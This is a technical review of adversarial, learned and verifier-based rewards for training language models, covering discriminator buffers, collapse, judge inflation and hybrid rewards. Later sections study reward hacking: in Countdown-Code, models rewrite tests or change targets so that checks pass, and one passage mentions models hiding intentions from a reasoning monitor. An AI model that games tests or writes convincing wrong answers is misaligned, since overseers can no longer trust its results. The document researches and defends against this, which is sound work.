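RARO's buffer was one part of a new method. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta tested the idea more directly in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) by adding a buffer to GAD and changing nothing else.

Their pool stores 4,096 complete comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's answer and an earlier answer by the student. Half of every discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from the current student. The pooled comparisons replace new ones in the batch, so the discriminator does no extra training. Once the pool is full, new comparisons push out the oldest, so it covers only about the last 16 of 748 steps. As in RARO, the policy learns only from new answers.

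The reason for the pool lies in what the discriminator learns. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score for an answer is

log( teacher's probability / student's probability ) + a constant for the prompt

where the student's probability depends on which student answers the discriminator sees. Suppose a student gives three kinds of answer: good answers, invented facts and needless refusals. It used to invent facts but has recently switched to refusing.

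| | Good answer | Invented facts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Current student | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Earlier students | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Score from current answers only | 0.47 | 0.69 | −1.50 |
| Score from an equal mixture | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

With current answers only, invented facts get the highest score because the student has almost stopped producing them. A large policy update could then make the student start inventing facts again. With the mixture, good answers get the highest score.

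Training the discriminator on old data doesn't stabilise every adversarial game. In the two-number game without a penalty, if half of q's training signal comes from the previous 16 values of p, the spiral grows by nearly 2% a step instead of 0.5%. The discriminator is updated partly against the policy's past values, and its single parameter can't represent several failures at once. A pool of old data is more likely to help when the policy can return to distinct kinds of bad answer and the discriminator is large enough to detect them all.

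Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama student three times each and used three language models as judges. The table shows average scores over four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means an answer is as good as the reference.

| Student and judge | Before training | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
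| Qwen2.5-7B, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judged by Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judged by Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1 to 2 points in each row. It also scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these share prompts and answers, so they aren't independent tests. For the Qwen student, the gains are often as large as GAD's own.

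The discriminator became steadier too. In one run, the standard deviation of its accuracy over time fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and its accuracy dropped below chance once instead of six times. Ma and colleagues caution that these figures depend on both the student and the discriminator, and that they haven't shown the steadier discriminator caused the better answers. Their theory doesn't establish this either, because it assumes that the pool reduces noise by more than the bias it introduces.

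The average accuracy was about 90% with or without the pool, and the students still improved. In the Klask experiment, accuracy was close to chance and the agent played poorly. Accuracy alone is therefore an unreliable measure of whether training is going well.

### Which remedies work in more than one field

Keeping old behaviour in the discriminator's training data has the broadest support. It adds little overhead and helped in both mathematics and chat, with different discriminators and buffer sizes. Ma and colleagues note that researchers have also used such buffers in image generation and robot imitation. RARO keeps everything, while the pool keeps about 16 steps, and nobody has yet established how much history the buffer should hold.

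Penalties on the discriminator have the strongest theoretical support but less consistent results. They are common in robotics and can matter on hard tasks, yet they made GAIL worse on the three games. The language-model experiments don't isolate the effect of these penalties, so recommending a particular one for language models would be premature.

Comparing answers in pairs improved results in both RARO and GAD, two language-model methods that have an expert or teacher answer to every prompt. Pairwise comparison may not work for robots, because there is rarely a recording that starts from exactly the robot's situation.

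Limiting the size of the reward also looks sensible. Li and colleagues arrived at a limit by analysing noise, Chirra and colleagues arrived at one independently through automated search, and RARO's rewards lie between 0 and 1 by design. But no one has tested the limit on its own in a language model.

None of these experiments shows that a policy and its discriminator converge. For RARO, Cai and colleagues used the checkpoint that scored best on separate validation problems, which is reasonable when training may still be oscillating. Like early stopping with a frozen reward model, this method needs an independent measure of quality.

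## What collapses during training, and why

A training run can stabilize on a worthless policy. Researchers call several different failures "collapse", and each needs its own measurement.

| What collapses | Measurement that detects it |
|---|---|
| The variety of the policy's outputs | The effective number of distinct outputs |
| The differences between scores in a group | The standard deviation within the group, relative to that of all scores at the same training step |
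| The link between the reward and the task | The gap between the reward and a check that plays no part in training |

Loss of variety in the policy and loss of accuracy in the reward can happen separately. For example, a policy that always gives the same correct answer has lost its variety, but its reward is still accurate.

### When the outputs narrow

Mode collapse is when a policy narrows to a few kinds of output. Suppose the reference behaviour is half output A and half output B, and the policy produces A 60% of the time. With GAIL's reward, the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.61 for A and 0.81 for B, because the policy produces A too often. A small update towards B is therefore right. But if the policy trained for a long time with these rewards fixed, it would end up producing only B. The next discriminator would give a much higher reward for A, but a policy that never produces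 A can't receive it.

The same thing happens with a fixed reward. A policy that maximises its average reward has no reason to produce anything except its highest-scoring output. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.001, as in GAD, an output that scores just 0.01 higher than another becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to it. A weak KL penalty therefore does little to protect variety.

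Training can narrow a policy's outputs even when the verifier is perfect. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer A with probability 0.6, another correct answer B with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer otherwise. Each answer has its own adjustable score. Correct answers always receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both A and B have an advantage of 0.2. But the policy produces A three times as often, so on average A's score rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's by only 0.04. If training continues in small steps until accuracy reaches 0.99, A's probability rises to about 0.90 and B's falls to 0.09.

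Early attempts to train language models adversarially had trouble producing varied text. SeqGAN (Yu et al., 2017) used policy gradients to train a text generator to score highly with a discriminator. The discriminator scored only finished sequences, so SeqGAN completed each partial sequence several times and averaged the scores, much as Math-Shepherd later did for reasoning steps.

In 2018, Caccia and colleagues showed that comparisons between adversarial methods and ordinary next-word training could be misleading, because a generator can improve the quality of its text by giving up variety. Lowering an ordinary model's sampling temperature has the same effect. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes word probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. When Caccia and colleagues compared the models over a range of temperatures, ordinary training gave a better combination of quality and variety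 than the adversarial methods.

### A discriminator that restored variety

More recently, researchers have used a discriminator to counter the narrowing caused by another reward. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords, without seeing the notes to come. At the end of each piece, the model received a single reward with three equally weighted parts:

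- **Coherence:** fixed reward models score how well the chords fit the melody. They learned this by telling real pairs of melody and chords from mismatched ones.
- **Rules:** penalties for invalid output, too much silence, stopping early, or playing the same chord more than four times in a row.
- **Realism:** the discriminator reads only the chords and pays −log(1 − D), as in GAIL.

Without the realism reward, the policy found a few simple chords that fit most melodies and kept repeating them. The penalty for repetition doesn't prevent a policy from alternating between two chords. One musician complained that an earlier system, ReaLchords, "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

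The discriminator trained much less often than the policy. During the first 200 of 1,000 policy updates, it trained once every five updates, or 40 times. After that, it trained only when the average reward it gave over the last three updates was above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. It therefore paused until it again scored the policy's chords as fairly realistic, and trained only 27 times in the remaining 800 updates.

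Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the fraction of the time that the melody's note belonged to the chord. For variety they used the Vendi Score, which compares every pair of outputs and estimates the effective number of different ones. If all the outputs are identical, the score is 1. If there are four completely different kinds in equal numbers, the score is 4. But if one kind makes up 90% of the outputs and the other three share the rest, the score is about 1.5.

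| Training | Harmony | Variety | Harmony, unseen dataset | Variety, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| PPO without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| PPO with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
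| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the variety that reinforcement learning had removed on the test set, and harmony improved slightly. Over three PPO runs, average variety was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a difference several times the variation between runs. Both versions had a bonus for less predictable chord choices, so that bonus alone was not enough to preserve variety.

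A higher Vendi Score isn't always better. The supervised model had the most variety, but its chords fit the melody worst, and on the unseen dataset its score was well above that of the original music. The score was also computed with an encoder from one of the coherence reward models. An independent encoder would have been a better check, though reusing this one shouldn't favour the version with the discriminator in any obvious way.

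Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems. They rated the version with the discriminator significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. But ReaLchords was trained on only one of the three datasets and without the bonus for unpredictability, so these ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

The discriminator was also insufficient without the other rewards. Doubling its weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing variety. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the policy exploited the remaining rewards with invalid chord sequences, even though the discriminator was still training. The main experiments didn't include a frozen discriminator, so it's unclear how much continued training mattered.

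### When the scores in a group become too similar

A policy can produce varied answers and still learn little if the evaluator gives them nearly equal scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to GAD's discriminator loss, −log σ(D_teacher − D_student), which compares each of the student's answers with the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers score 1 and −1. The losses are 0.313 and 0.049, with a mean of 0.181. If both student answers score 0, their average score is unchanged, but the mean loss falls to 0.127. Because the loss curve is convex, the mean loss for any fixed average score is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. The update also pushes down the score of 1 almost six times as hard as the score of −1. GRPO needs the discriminator to distinguish among the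 student's answers, but the discriminator learns to separate them from the teacher's.

The loss has no term that preserves the differences in score between the student's answers, but the scores need not all become equal. The average score can also change, and the ideal discriminator in Ma and colleagues' analysis still gives different scores to answers whose teacher-to-student frequency ratios differ.

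Nearly equal scores can do more harm than identical ones, because GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 become advantages of 1 and −1, just as scores of 1 and −1 would. If the discriminator's error raises the second score by 0.03, the order reverses and the policy gets a full-strength update in the wrong direction. The same error would make almost no difference to scores of 1 and −1.

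Cui and colleagues measured how often this happened in a GAD run with 192,000 groups of eight answers. In about 8.6% of the groups, the scores' standard deviation was less than 0.15 times that of all the scores at the same step. This share barely changed from the first third of training to the last, so "collapse" is a slightly misleading word for what happened in this run. In another GAD run, with a smaller student, generating twice as many answers per prompt reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

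The correction has two parts. The first adds a small term to the discriminator's loss that pulls the sorted scores in each group towards evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered on the group's average. For two answers, the targets are 0.67 above and below that average. Because the targets move with the average, the term affects only the differences between scores.

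The second part changes the rewards before GRPO calculates the advantages. It standardises the scores in each group, raises their absolute values to the power of 1.5, and restores the signs. Standardised scores of 2 and 0.5 become 2.83 and 0.35, so the ratio between them rises from 4 to 8. This keeps the scores in the same order but gives those far from the group mean more weight relative to those near it.

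With both parts, weak groups stayed below 2% of the total, and each contained eight identical answers. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, four small students scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher on the main chat test than they did with GAD. Human comparisons also showed an improvement. The table shows what each part contributed for two students, after one or two epochs of adversarial training.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-3B, one epoch | Qwen2.5-3B, two epochs | Qwen2.5-1.5B, one epoch | Qwen2.5-1.5B, two epochs |
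|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GAD) | 48.44 | 48.52 | 46.05 | 46.37 |
| Discriminator's loss only | 47.52 | 49.60 | 46.40 | 47.38 |
| Rewards only | 48.88 | 48.95 | 46.44 | 46.69 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 | 47.36 | 47.70 |

The combination did best every time, but restoring the spread on its own made the larger student worse after one epoch. This suggests that the small spread was only part of the problem. A simpler remedy would be to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that groups with nearly equal scores cause only small updates. The main comparisons don't include this option.

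### When the reward rises without any improvement

A policy can exploit a fixed evaluator. If the evaluator also keeps learning, both could come to rely on the same shortcut, and the reward would rise without any real improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* claims that policies and evaluators often converge on shared blind spots in this way.

The two studies it cites for this are weak support, judging by its descriptions of them. In one, refreshing the reward model could reduce over-optimisation under some conditions. In the other, models learned to hide their intentions from a monitor that read their reasoning. Neither description includes the evaluator learning the policy's shortcut.

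The closest experiment, in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), used the same Qwen3-4B model as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each GSM8K training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. A separate check, not used in training, compared the final answers with the answer key.

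After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers on the test set, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's scores did not inflate when Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

But the judge didn't need to change for this to happen. On a sample of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Judges from other model families, which weren't used in training, also accepted more of them. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that many models would accept. This is better evidence that judges already shared a weakness than that the policy and judge drifted together.

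The effect also depended on the policy making many mistakes. The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy with 90% accuracy can be overrated by at most 10 percentage points. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, the gap was only about 9 points in one test. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate became inflated in three of five runs.

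### Rewarding agreement

Majority voting provides clearer evidence of an evaluator changing with the policy. The policy answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward, so the evaluator is only a summary of the policy's own answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training on this reward moves all of the policy's probability onto the answer that was already most likely, whether or not it is right.

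Voting can still give mostly correct rewards for a while, even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 31. Of ten attempts, two say 41, one says 31 and the other seven give seven different wrong numbers. The vote picks 41, so the two 41s are wrongly rewarded and the 31 wrongly gets nothing, but the other seven correctly get nothing. If training later removes this variety and all ten attempts say 41, every reward is wrong and rewards no longer track whether answers are correct.

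*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The share of correct rewards fell from near 95% to about 80% as the answers became more alike. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model trained on science questions gave the final answer 0 to two unrelated problems. Its reasoning had reached the right answer to both, but 0 earned full reward because every attempt agreed on it.

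These failures aren't inevitable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting led to sharp declines in three models, while a version that also used rephrased questions remained stable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described it as an open question when training without labels works.

### Why joint drift remains unproven

Training an evaluator alongside the policy can also improve both. In *CoVerRL*, one model solves problems and checks solutions. Majority votes provide the labels for training it as a checker, and the checker filters out questions where the most common answer looks wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the checker's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model's first answers were 2.7 percentage points more accurate than with voting alone.

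*Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one that kept training alongside the policy. With the fixed model, the training reward rose to nearly 1, while accuracy on MATH problems fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58%. We'd expect the opposite if joint training usually led the policy and the reward model to the same shortcut.

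I think the evaluator's own objective explains much of this. A discriminator like GAIL's has a higher loss when it mistakes the policy's behaviour for the expert's, so training it lowers the reward for any shortcut it can detect. A majority vote has no objective that does this. RARO falls in between. In the runs where its critic always declared a tie, both the policy and the critic earned a steady reward that no longer depended on the quality of the answers. But learning stopped in those runs, so even they aren't a clear example of rewards rising without improvement.

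A direct test of joint drift would be to save the evaluator at several points in training and have each version score the same set of answers with known correctness. If later versions accepted more of the wrong answers while the policy learned to produce more like them, that would be good evidence of joint drift. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar measurement for judges that use written criteria, with a fixed judge or human labels for comparison, but says that testing it remains an open task.

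## Whether a learned signal can be tied to a checked result

Cheng and colleagues checked the final answers to only a tenth of the problems, and this was enough to stop their policy from gaming its step scores. The result suggests that a designer may be able to use a learned reward and a verifier together. The verifier can check whether answers are right, and the learned reward can score what the verifier doesn't measure, such as which of two wrong answers came closer or whether a correct program is readable. How well this works depends on what happens when the two signals disagree.

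### Ranking answers within the verifier's groups

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, let a reward model rank only answers that the verifier has judged alike. Their method, HERO, which Tao and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, divides the answers to a prompt into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores to a number s, which is 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest. The rewards are then

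- **rejected answers:** −α + 2αs
- **accepted answers:** 1 − β + 2βs

Suppose α and β are both 0.05. The verifier accepts two answers that the reward model scores at 2 and 6, and rejects two that it scores at 1 and 7. The accepted answers receive rewards of 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones −0.05 and 0.05. The answer scored at 7 therefore receives far less than either accepted answer, despite having the highest reward model score. Accepted answers always receive more than rejected ones as long as α + β is less than 1.

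Each answer still gets a single reward at the end, although the paper's title calls this reward "dense". The reward model makes the reward's scale finer but doesn't add rewards for individual steps.

A finer scale is useful because verifiers reject many correct answers. Tao and colleagues tested several verifiers on 750 answers to problems with awkward answer formats. The best rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

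They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems. Each cell in the table shows the average accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check, followed by the average on two whose answers are hard to check.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
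| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best throughout and also beat both baselines by 2 to 6 points on a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times as large made little difference. The reward-model runs on hard and mixed problems have identical scores on all four easily checked benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

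HERO also gives different rewards to answers in a group when the verifier rejects all of them. These differences are small, but GRPO magnifies them if it divides by the group's standard deviation. The narrow reward range then limits the reward model's influence only in groups where the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others. When the verifier accepts or rejects every answer, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores.

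HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger for prompts on which the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any factor shared by the whole group, so the weight matters only if the algorithm applies it after the division or skips the division.

### Using step scores only when every answer fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a learned reward only when the verifier has nothing to teach. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, a frozen process reward model takes over. For step j of a solution with S steps, the method adds up the scores from that step onwards:

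cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

It then subtracts the average c of all the steps in the group from each step's c and divides by the standard deviation of c. Suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.6 and 0.2. The first solution's steps get advantages of 1.71, 0.23 and −1.08, and the second's get 0.07 and −0.92. The update therefore reinforces the first two steps of the first solution and discourages the third.

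Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Averaging their results gives:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the verifier | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO, with the verifier | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
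| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate made the largest difference, adding about 17 points when used with the product of step scores and 6 when used with VeriGate's own advantages. With the gate in place, giving each step its own advantage added only 1.1 points over a single learned reward for the whole answer. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, trailed by only slightly more.

The paper reports that average accuracy improved by about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of relative improvements, and the absolute gains were 3.0 and 1.6 points. For the larger model, solving one more of the 30 problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination counts as a 50% improvement.

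Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every c doesn't change the advantages. But raising every step's score can change them, because c then rises more for early steps and in longer solutions. A ten-step solution with scores of 0.5 gives its first step a c of 5, while a three-step solution with scores of 0.9 gives its first step only 2.7. The policy may therefore still gain by adding steps, though the training signal comes from the verifier again once an answer in the group is right.

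VeriGate reduced the share of prompts without any correct answer faster than GRPO did. But on prompts that still had no correct answer after one epoch of GRPO, accuracy stayed close to zero with both methods. Step scores can keep changing the policy on such prompts, but this experiment provides little evidence that they lead it to correct answers.

### Training step rewards on final results

HERO and VeriGate both use frozen reward models, which can become outdated as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the verifier to keep its step rewards up to date. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the implicit rewards behind ImplicitPRM. Each token's reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the reward model to its probability under the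 reference model, and these rewards add up to β times the log ratio for the whole answer. A logistic function turns this total into a predicted probability that the answer is correct, so the reward model can learn from the verifier's correctness labels for whole answers, without step labels.

With β at 0.05, a token gets a reward of 0.055 if the reward model assigns it three times the probability that the reference model does. If the reward for the whole answer is 2.2, the predicted probability that the answer is correct is 90%.

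One round of training works like this:

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and the verifier checks them.
2. The algorithm drops prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model scores every token in the remaining answers and trains on the verifier's verdicts.
4. For each token, the algorithm adds up the token rewards from there onwards and adds the final result, after subtracting baselines calculated from the other answers.
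5. The policy trains on these advantages.

The reward model starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first every token reward is zero.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. After 240 steps, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% when trained with the verifier alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. Their method reached the same training reward as the verifier alone in 40% as many steps. Each step took about 28% longer, so the total time was roughly half. An advantage of about 4 points remained when they trained for longer or sampled 16 answers per prompt.

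They also compared frozen and updated versions of a reward model trained on 500,000 extra examples. During training, the frozen version became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the updated version became better and produced a better policy. Both versions started from the same model, so this is good evidence for updating the reward model. Starting from the reference model worked better still, perhaps because it was closer to the policy.

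The policy receives these token rewards whether or not the verifier accepts the answer, so a wrong answer can still earn a positive total. If the policy learns to collect token rewards with wrong answers, the verifier labels those answers as wrong, and the reward model learns to score them lower. This corrects the reward model after it makes a mistake, whereas HERO's grouping limits the mistake's effect from the start.

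### Adding or multiplying

Cui and colleagues add the learned reward to the checked result, as do DIRECT's mixed reward and the methods that clip step scores or take differences between them. Another option is to multiply the two. Suppose the verifier gives 1 or 0 and a discriminator gives D:

| Behaviour | Verifier | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked solution that passes | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
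| Honest solution that passes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both rules rank the honest solution first and the honest failure last, but the sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter because a policy must choose between an honest method, which works with some probability p, and a hack that always passes.

With addition, honest attempts earn 0.9 + 0.6p on average and hacking earns 1.02, so hacking earns more when p is below 20%. With multiplication, honest attempts earn 0.5p on average and hacking earns 0.02, so hacking earns more only when p is below 4%. At a success rate of 10%, hacking earns more only with addition. If honest failures also had a D of 0.5, the threshold would rise to 52% for addition and stay at 4% for multiplication.

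Giving D more weight in the sum makes hacking less attractive, but it can also reward the policy more for looking convincing without solving the problem than for solving it. If D counts three times as much, the hacked solution earns 1.06, the honest solution 2.5 and the honest failure 2.7.

Multiplication doesn't prevent hacking in every group. If one answer is a hack and three are honest failures, the rewards are 0.02, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the hack an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get. If one of the failures were an honest success instead, the hack's advantage would be −0.51. The product therefore works best when the policy already succeeds honestly sometimes.

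### A test that the model can rewrite

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which this kind of hacking is easy to measure. A language model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model can cheat by changing the target to 15 and adding the numbers, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

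The proxy reward is 1 if the files the model returns pass the test. The true reward, which training doesn't use, compares the solution with the original problem.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy reward, only two learned to cheat. They then tried fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All these solutions had passed the proxy check, but about 1.2% were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, but after both stages it cheated on over 96% of test problems.

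The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Of this model's solutions that passed the visible tests, an automatic monitor flagged 38% as cheating, up from 3%. Unlike METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, this experiment shows that training on a flawed check can teach a model to cheat, especially if it has already seen a few examples.

### Multiplying correctness by a discriminator's score

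Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested multiplication on Countdown-Code. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), pays

R = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's answers from demonstrations. Damani and colleagues use the discriminator's output, D, directly as the reward because it lies between 0 and 1. A reward that could be negative might penalise the policy for passing the check.

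They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on demonstrations from o4-mini, 10% of which were cheats, and then applied several kinds of reinforcement learning:

- **Proxy reward only:** the model cheated on more than 96% of problems, whether the KL penalty had a weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01.
- **Discriminator only:** the model rarely cheated, but its accuracy hardly improved.
- **VARL:** true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward, and the hacking rate was 1%.

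The KL penalties were probably too weak to matter much. If the fine-tuned model cheats 10% of the time, a policy that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while the proxy reward rises by about 0.7 if the fine-tuned model also solves 20% of the problems honestly. A weight of about 0.3 would cancel the gain, but Damani and colleagues tested no weight above 0.01. They argue that KL is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

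With VARL, hacking increased briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise the hacks once they became common. The formula for the best discriminator supports this. If the policy hacks 96% of the time and 10% of the demonstrations contain hacks, the discriminator's output D for a hack is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09.

But if the policy cheats only 1% of the time, the same formula gives cheats a D of 0.91, and cheating should become attractive again. A policy that matched the demonstrations exactly would cheat 10% of the time, so VARL did better than the theory predicts, perhaps because the policy's cheats looked different from o4-mini's.

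The 1% may also leave out some cheating. Damani and colleagues measure hacking by running the model's solution file against a clean copy of the test. In the original version of Countdown-Code, a model can pass even an unmodified test by changing the target in the solution file. Unless the clean copy used by Damani and colleagues restores the original numbers and target, their check would count this trick as a correct answer. Khalifa and colleagues found that the same Qwen model used this trick in all its hacks when they trained it without demonstrations.

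When Damani and colleagues replaced the product with a sum, the results on Countdown-Code changed substantially because hacked answers still earned a reward. On a bug-fixing task, the sum and the product performed about equally well. Small edits there looked more like human fixes, so the discriminator's reward didn't conflict with the verifier's.

### Simpler ways to stop the hacking

Khalifa and colleagues reduced hacking in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without using a discriminator. Removing examples of hacking from the fine-tuning data kept it near zero and gave a true accuracy of about 78%, the highest of any method they tried. They also tried reducing the reward whenever the model had tampered with a file, which a program can detect by comparing the file with the original. This kept hacking below 20% while true accuracy continued to improve. Stern warnings in the prompt also reduced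 hacking, but the strictest warning reduced true accuracy to zero.

Damani and colleagues didn't compare VARL with clean demonstrations or a tampering penalty, and the two papers used models of different sizes, so we can't tell whether VARL would beat these simpler fixes. If a designer knows about a loophole, closing it is the obvious first step. A discriminator is more useful against loopholes that nobody has listed, provided most of the demonstrations don't exploit them and the discriminator can detect the difference.

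### Preserving qualities that the check ignores

VARL's other two experiments are closer to its main purpose of preserving qualities that the verifier doesn't measure. The first used 22,000 buggy programs with human fixes. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, roughly the same as training on the unit tests alone. But the model trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones.

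The second experiment used 25,000 story prompts from Reddit. The "verifiable" reward came from a language model judge that chose between the policy's story and a human one, so VARL multiplied two learned signals. A different judge preferred VARL's stories to the human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training on the first judge's reward alone did slightly better, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones in style.

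The discriminator in the story experiment received short summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. When Damani and colleagues gave it the raw stories instead, it relied heavily on length, which caused large swings in the length of the policy's stories and lowered the judge's reward. The summaries removed this shortcut, but someone had to decide what to include in them.

Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it. They also caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking. The method needs a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations, and they leave cases with few demonstrations or noisy verifiers to future work.

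### When the verifier is silent or wrong

A verifier can keep a learned reward in check only if it gives useful verdicts. The four methods do different things when every answer to a prompt fails:

| Method | Some answers pass and others fail | Every answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | Reward model ranks answers within each group | Reward model ranks all the answers |
| VeriGate | Verifier alone | Step scores alone |
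| Implicit process rewards | Final result plus token rewards | Algorithm drops the prompt |
| VARL | Discriminator grades the answers that pass | Every reward is zero |

Multiplying by the verifier's result therefore doesn't help with all-fail groups. HERO and VeriGate do provide a signal for these groups, but nothing prevents the reward model from scoring the wrong kind of answer higher.

The verifier's mistakes also affect the reward in every method. If VARL used the best rule-based verifier from Tao and colleagues' test, it would give no reward for 32% of the correct answers to such problems, however highly the discriminator scored them. HERO can rank those answers above other rejected answers, but not above an answer the verifier accepts.

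False acceptances cause the opposite problem. For *PRIME*, a benchmark for verifiers, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts examine responses to 2,500 university-level science and engineering questions. In 17% of the responses, the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. A gate that checks only the final answer would accept all of these.

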